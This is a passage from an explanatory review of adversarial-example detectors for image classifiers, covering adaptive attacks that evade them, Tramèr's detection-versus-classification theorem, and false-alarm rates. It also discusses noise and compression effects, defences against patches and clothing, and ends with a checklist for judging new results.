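Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence by Bafna and colleagues against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. The defence keeps only an image's largest cosine coefficients before classifying it. Bafna and colleagues had reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 pixels changed, but their adversarial images were made to fool a classifier without the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence and the classifier together, the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels. Fooling an undefended classifier takes about 15, so the defence added no measurable protection.

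*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) evaluates four detectors. One of them, by Tian and colleagues, runs each image through two networks, the second of which begins with a wavelet transform. It flags the image if their predictions differ in a suspicious way, much like the detectors that compare predictions before and after simplifying the image.

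Bryniarski and colleagues argue that earlier attacks often failed because they added the classifier's error and the detector's score together. The search could then use up its steps pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gave the correct label. Their attack works on whichever goal is not yet met, fooling the classifier or evading the detector, and is designed to avoid undoing progress on the other.

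The original evaluation of the wavelet detector reported an attack success rate of no more than 9% at ε = 0.01. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the new attack succeeded 93.1% of the time at ε = 0.01 and 100% of the time at ε = 0.031. Even with the threshold set to flag half of all clean images, it succeeded 76.6% and 98.4% of the time, respectively. In every case, the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

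Bryniarski and colleagues also attacked a detector for ImageNet photographs that looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. FeatureLens uses such differences too, but summarises them differently. Attack success at ε = 0.01 rose from about 3% to 98.8%. Bryniarski and colleagues had replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network, so this result tests the detector's features more directly than it tests the original system.

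### A parallel case in deepfake video

Detectors of AI-generated face videos have a similar problem. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* that many of these detectors depend on a video's amplitude spectrum over time, which records how strongly its brightness varies at each rate. To make a detector ignore this information, they trained it on videos alongside copies with distorted amplitudes.

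On unaltered videos, the detector's average AUROC over six datasets was 93.3%. Four kinds of fixed distortion lowered the average only to between 87% and 90%. But when an attacker with full access chose the distortion for each video, the average fell to 66.01%. The attacker could multiply each amplitude by anything from about 0.61 to 1.65. Four other detectors averaged between 46.7% and 59.5% under the same kind of attack.

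When Gu and colleagues removed all amplitude information, their detector still scored 79.6%. Amplitudes chosen by an attacker therefore did more damage than removing amplitude altogether, which suggests that the detector still relied on amplitude despite its training. These attacks made fake videos harder to recognise rather than changing an image classifier's label, so the figures do not apply to the detectors in the earlier sections. They do show how much tests with fixed distortions can underestimate the damage from an informed attacker.

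### Detectors that still need an adaptive test

Harder and colleagues describe SpectralDefense's performance against adaptive attacks as an open question. Attacks that ignore the detector also produced the results for Kumar's tail-energy test, both studies of the (k, p) point, and Cheng and colleagues' combined detector. The AutoAttack results of Lorenz and colleagues have the same limitation, because AutoAttack does not use the detector's score in its search.

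Some of these detectors would be hard to attack directly. The (k, p) detector, for instance, relies on a count, which has no gradient. ME-Net's rebuilding step had no usable gradient either, but attackers got around this with an approximation. Some newer work includes stronger tests from the start. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on inconsistencies between a network's layers, tests its detector with Bryniarski and colleagues' protocol and other attacks.

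### How defenders can respond

A detector that attackers can evade can still be useful if evading it forces them to make larger or less effective changes. The wavelet and cosine defences above offered little or no such benefit. A better example is the defence in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which targets printed patches and clothing patterns that hide people from detection software. These patterns have unusually large wavelet coefficients. The defence blurs any region where the coefficients are too large, then passes the image to an adversarially trained network.

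Blurring and adversarial training work well together because evading one makes the attack weaker against the other. For example, an attacker can avoid the blurring by using fainter patterns, but adversarial training helps the network resist those. Against attacks designed for this defence, Zhang and colleagues report a 21.73% improvement in average precision, a standard measure of object detection, over earlier defences. The combination may not help with the invisible perturbations in the earlier sections, which are already faint.

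Singular values and Fourier coefficients could also complement each other, because stripes that barely change the tail of the singular values stand out in the Fourier spectrum. But an attacker who has to keep two scores normal loses only about two of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can be changed. Adding more components does not guarantee safety either. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that combines many networks, each trained on a different task, and reduced its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at ε = 0.031.

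Randomness makes a detector less predictable, but attackers can average over it, as they did with ME-Net. Another defence in the same study blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. It was about 57% accurate at ε = 8/255 under its designers' own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack and lowered the accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence. Randomness can also cause errors on unaltered images, as it sometimes did when ME-Net happened to delete the wrong pixels.

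Many attackers lack full knowledge of the system. ME-Net was between 91% and 94% accurate on adversarial images made with a separate copy of the network, while an undefended network was at most 25% accurate. Attackers who cannot copy the network may have to send it many slightly different images, which can be detected. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a detector that looks for suspiciously similar images among those sent to a model and usually spots an attack within the first five queries. Attacks with full access to the detector's image encoder needed roughly 100 times as many queries.

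Keeping a detector secret is less promising when it relies on a simple statistic. Kumar's test depends on a starting position and two thresholds, which an attacker could estimate from similar photographs. Tramèr and colleagues consider tests against attackers who don't know about the defence a useful sanity check, but argue that such tests should not be the main evidence for it.

Defenders can also train a detector on attacks that try to evade it. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network this way to check the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the detector's AUROC was 79%. When it flagged about 5% of clean images, 57% of successful attacks on the classifier still got past it. These figures were nearly the same for two attack methods not used in training.

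The detector did much worse when the attack had an L2 limit of 3.0 instead. On CIFAR-10, 96% of attacks got past it, compared with 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on STL-10's 96 × 96 photographs. The L2 attack could therefore make larger changes than any the detector was trained on for CIFAR-10, but not for STL-10.

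### Is detection easier than classification?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. The case for detectors often rests on the idea that detection is easier. Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε.

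The theorem states that any system that is robust in this sense at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is at least as robust at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on the image, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If the system rejects the image, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

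The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search will find an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts the clean image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the clean one. The system is robust within that distance, so any label it gives the found image must be correct.

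Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. It may reject many clean images, however, because it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

Searching every image within ε/2 is generally intractable for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. It also does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr argues that we should still be suspicious of strong claims about detectors, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. This argument would be weaker if someone found a way to gain robustness from much more computation at test time.

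To apply the theorem, Tramèr estimated each system's robust accuracy by starting from 100% and subtracting the classifier's error rate on clean images, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed. The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, for example, implied at least 76% robust accuracy at ε = 5/255, while the best ImageNet classifier reached 30%. This comparison is loose because Hendrycks and Gimpel used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet photographs. The results for feature squeezing implied at least 67% at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

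The same check works on Fourier detectors. Lorenz and colleagues' image detector caught every AutoAttack image on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with about 4% false positives. If the classifier were 95% accurate on clean images, this would imply at least 91% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best classifier in 2021 reached 79%. The detector did poorly on FAB and Square Attack, which was already a reason to doubt such a high figure. Harder and colleagues' PGD result implies about 70%, partly because their classifier was only 83% accurate on clean images. That is not suspiciously high, but the estimate still assumes that no other attack within the same limit would do better than PGD.

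Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their robustness is mathematically proven. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at ε = 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255, almost exactly what the theorem predicts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results, from attacks on the detector itself, imply a robust accuracy of only about 30% at 4/255, well below what classifiers had achieved by 2021.

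## How should a reported detection rate be read?

A high detection rate can be misleading even when attackers know nothing about the detector. Most of the tests described so far used about as many adversarial images as clean ones, but a working system may receive very few adversarial images. Its clean images may also be noisier, more heavily processed or more varied than those in the tests.

### Why most alarms can be false

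Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million images, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 99,900 of the 999,000 clean images. Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms, about 0.9%, are real.

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than 900 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.09%, or about one clean image in 1,110.

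| False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.09% | 50% |

The result also depends on how common attacks are. If one image in ten were an attack, half of the original detector's alarms would be real. The consequences of a false alarm matter too. A 10% false positive rate might be acceptable in a system that sends flagged images to a slower second check, but probably not in one that rejects them.

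Accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show this problem. FeatureLens, the detector by Yang and colleagues, was 99.7% accurate on Carlini–Wagner images. If its errors were split evenly between clean and adversarial images, it would flag 0.3% of clean images. With one attack per 1,000 images, only a quarter of its alarms would be real, and it would be less accurate than a detector that never raised an alarm, which would be right 99.9% of the time.

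Small tests can't establish a very low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of n clean images, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 clean images with no false alarms. Jere and colleagues used 128 clean images for each version of the (k, p) detector, so even no false alarms would only have shown that the rate was below about 2.3%.

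### Is the usual attack budget too easy to detect?

RobustBench publicly ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its best-known test uses AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue that this budget is unrealistically large because even a simple detector catches nearly all the attacks. They also argue that results on such small images may not carry over to larger ones.

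They tested the Fourier detectors from SpectralDefense on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet photographs and celebrity faces. They shrank the photographs and faces to 32, 64 and 128 pixels square and used five budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table shows the results for 128-pixel ImageNet photographs when the detector's classifier is a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). The false positive rates are calculated from F1 scores, as in the earlier AutoAttack table.

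| ε | Image detector, detected | Image detector, false positives | Feature-map detector, detected | Feature-map detector, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 33% | 99.7% | 3% |
| 4/255 | 83.0% | 46% | 99.7% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 59.0% | 47% | 99.0% | 21% |
| 1/255 | 52.7% | 50% | 93.3% | 38% |
| 0.5/255 | 55.0% | 55% | 86.0% | 56% |

AutoAttack fooled the undefended classifier on at least 98% of these photographs at every budget. An attacker could therefore use one-sixteenth of the usual budget, at which the image detector did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the attack's success rate fell to 23% at the smallest budget.

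Larger images made the attack easier to detect at ε = 8/255. The image detector missed 11% of attacks on 32-pixel ImageNet photographs, 4.3% at 64 pixels and 0.7% at 128 pixels. At ε = 2/255 there was no such trend, with miss rates of 46%, 40% and 41%.

The paper's main measure is the share of images on which an attack both fools the classifier and escapes detection. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a detector can score well by flagging almost every image. On CIFAR-100, the image detector, a random forest, missed only 10% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged about 90% of clean images. In its other tests against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, it missed between 41% and 55% of them.

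These results support the claim that the images AutoAttack usually produces are easy to detect. AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, so the results don't show that every attack within 8/255 is easy to detect. Easy detection of one attack also doesn't make RobustBench unsuitable for its purpose, which is to measure how well classifiers resist attacks within a fixed budget.

### Harmless images that look like attacks

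Camera sensor noise can have nearly the same singular values as a noise-like attack. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has a standard deviation of 8/255, its singular values are spread almost exactly like those of random signs at ε = 8/255. A test that uses only singular values could not distinguish the two.

Much weaker noise could also cause false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 has a total energy of about 0.047. If the image's tail had almost no energy, adding 17% of the noise energy there would be enough to cross Kumar's upper threshold of 0.008.

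Sharpening has a similar effect. A common method blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original, and adds part of the difference back. In the four-pixel image from the first section, the blurred copy is an even grey and the difference is the faint chequerboard. Adding half the difference raises the second singular value from 0.2 to 0.3 and the tail energy from 0.04 to 0.09. The earlier attack on the same image, which strengthened the chequerboard by 0.03 per pixel, raised the tail energy only to 0.068.

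These effects of noise and sharpening on singular values are mathematical predictions, and no published study appears to have measured how often a singular-value detector flags noisy or sharpened photographs. The evidence is better for other detectors. Noise in clean images lowered the AUROC of Cheng and colleagues' detector, which uses dataset PCA, and the detector Wang and colleagues trained on faces flagged ordinary scenes.

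*Feature-Filter* reports tests of a detector that removes an image's finest cosine waves and flags the image if its label changes. With 90% of the frequencies kept along each axis, the detector flagged none of a small sample of clean ImageNet photographs (apparently 50). In a separate test on photographs with harmless Gaussian noise, only about 79% passed, which suggests a false positive rate of about 21%.

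However, the second test may have compared the classifier's labels with the correct answers, in which case many of the apparent false alarms were ordinary mistakes by the classifier. That would explain why, when the test counted the top five labels instead of only the first, the share of noisy images that passed (93.2%) was very close to the classifier's ordinary top-five accuracy (93.7%).

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, ran a clearer test on detectors that rebuild images with neural networks. They added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel of MNIST digits, which raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3%. An ideal detector would not distinguish these digits from clean ones, so its AUROC would be 50%. The AUROC was 61% for MagNet and 72% for a detector based on PuVAE, a method for cleaning images. Both detectors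 therefore tended to rate the harmlessly noisy digits as more suspicious than the clean ones.

Kalaria and colleagues reduced this problem by using the predicted label when rebuilding the image. A noisy 7 that the classifier still labels as a 7 is easy to rebuild, but an adversarial 7 labelled as a 2 is hard to rebuild as a 2. Their detector had an AUROC of 52% on noise and at least 95% on the attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10 it also did not respond to noise, but its AUROC was only 78% for PGD and 75% for DeepFool.

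A fair noise test should match the noise to the attack. In *When Not to Classify* (2017), the noise added to clean MNIST digits had the same mean and variance as the FGSM perturbations. A detector that separates the noisy digits from the attacked ones must be using more than the size of the change.

### Compression, resizing and blur

Ordinary processing can also remove the signal that a detector needs. Suppose software halves the width and height of a 224 × 224 image by averaging each block of four pixels. A random-sign perturbation with ε = 8/255 has an energy of 49.4 before averaging. Averaging cuts its variance to a quarter and leaves a quarter as many pixels, so its energy falls to about 3.1. The energy of a smooth photograph falls only to a quarter, so the ratio of the perturbation's energy to the image's also falls to a quarter. The same averaging removes a chequerboard perturbation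 completely.

JPEG compression removes fine detail by rounding. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the cosine transform to each block, and rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a set step. With the standard table at quality 50, the step for the finest wave is 99 on a scale from 0 to 255, so any coefficient smaller than 49.5 in magnitude becomes zero. In a greyscale image, random signs at ε = 8/255 give each coefficient a standard deviation of 8. Unless the photograph contains that wave, rounding will almost always erase the attack's contribution to it.

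No published study appears to have tested a singular-value detector on compressed or resized images, so the loss of signal is only a prediction. Such processing can also stop the attack from working. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) reports that moderate JPEG compression greatly reduced the number of misclassified adversarial images and slightly increased the number of misclassified normal ones. Scaling, blur and rotation had similar effects.

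Light processing may not be enough to stop an attack, however. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks that make AI-generated images pass as real. JPEG compression at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression hurt them more than it helped, and the attacks generally still worked.

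An attacker can also design perturbations to survive JPEG compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes perturbations of this kind, which people can add to their own photographs to prevent others from turning them into deepfakes. In the example shown, the perturbation's energy was concentrated in the low and middle frequencies. An attack built this way might both survive compression and avoid the frequencies that many detectors examine.

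### Patches and clothing

The patches and clothing patterns that hide people from detection software change only some of the pixels in an image, but by large amounts. They are plainly visible, so limits such as ε = 8/255 do not apply to them.

Singular values are poorly suited to finding a patch because they describe the whole image and don't show where a change is. A 50-pixel square patch also changes each colour channel by a matrix of rank at most 50. High-contrast noise inside the patch could still raise the tail energy, but a few large blocks of colour might not. Such blocks would remain after truncation, so the label might stay the same and the (k, p) detector might pass the image. These are predictions too, because the studies of Kumar's test and the (k, p) point did not include patches.

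The wavelet defence by Zhang and colleagues repairs images but does not flag them as adversarial. It blurs regions with unusually large wavelet coefficients. It makes several versions of each image, using different numbers of wavelet scales up to three, then looks for people in each version and combines the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about the defence. The scores below are average precision, for which 100% is perfect:

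| Images | Adversarial training alone | With the wavelet defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Printed patch | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6% | 62.0% |
| Pattern covering the clothing | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| Camouflage clothing | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The defence helped least against camouflage clothing, whose four fixed colours limit how large the wavelet coefficients can be. It also depended on each wavelet covering only part of the image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelets with Fourier or cosine waves, which extend across the whole image, average precision on the printed patch fell to about 55%, the same as without the defence.

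The defence can mark harmless regions and still keep a steady score on clean photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can blur ordinary T-shirt patterns, but software can usually still recognise a person in a blurred shirt. If the same system raised an alarm for every marked region, those patterns would become false positives.

### How much does each method cost to run?

The tail-energy test needs one SVD per colour channel and no extra runs of the classifier. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that takes roughly 100 million arithmetic operations, compared with billions for one run of a network such as ResNet-50. Jere and colleagues found that producing a low-rank version of such a photograph took less than a second on a 2017-era graphics card, regardless of the rank.

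The (k, p) search takes much more computation because it can run the classifier up to 224 times. In the invented example from the section on rebuilding images, the adversarial photograph needed 75 runs and the clean one 185. Clean images, which are the most common, are also the slowest to check because they keep their labels for longer. A binary search would need only about eight runs, but it could find the wrong label change if the label switches back and forth.

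| Method | Runs per image | Reported time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tail energy | 1 | not reported |
| (k, p) search | up to 224 | not reported |
| *Feature-Filter* | 2 | 0.035 seconds |
| Wavelet defence | 4 | 0.057 seconds |

The two times were measured on different hardware, so the number of runs is a better basis for comparison. The wavelet defence runs an object detector that took 0.023 seconds per image without the defence.

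### A checklist for new results

- Look for the false positive rate and the number of clean images behind it, then work out what share of alarms would be real at a plausible rate of attacks.
- Check the size of the perturbations. A result at ε = 8/255 reveals little about smaller budgets or minimum-norm attacks.
- See whether the clean images include ones that the classifier gets wrong, and ones with noise matched to the attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with noise, blur and other common damage.
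- Make sure that clean and adversarial images went through the same resizing and compression, and that the attacks still worked afterwards.
- Compare the detector with a simple alternative, such as the classifier's confidence or a blur.
- Find out whether anyone has attacked the detector itself.
- Count the extra classifier runs needed for a clean image.
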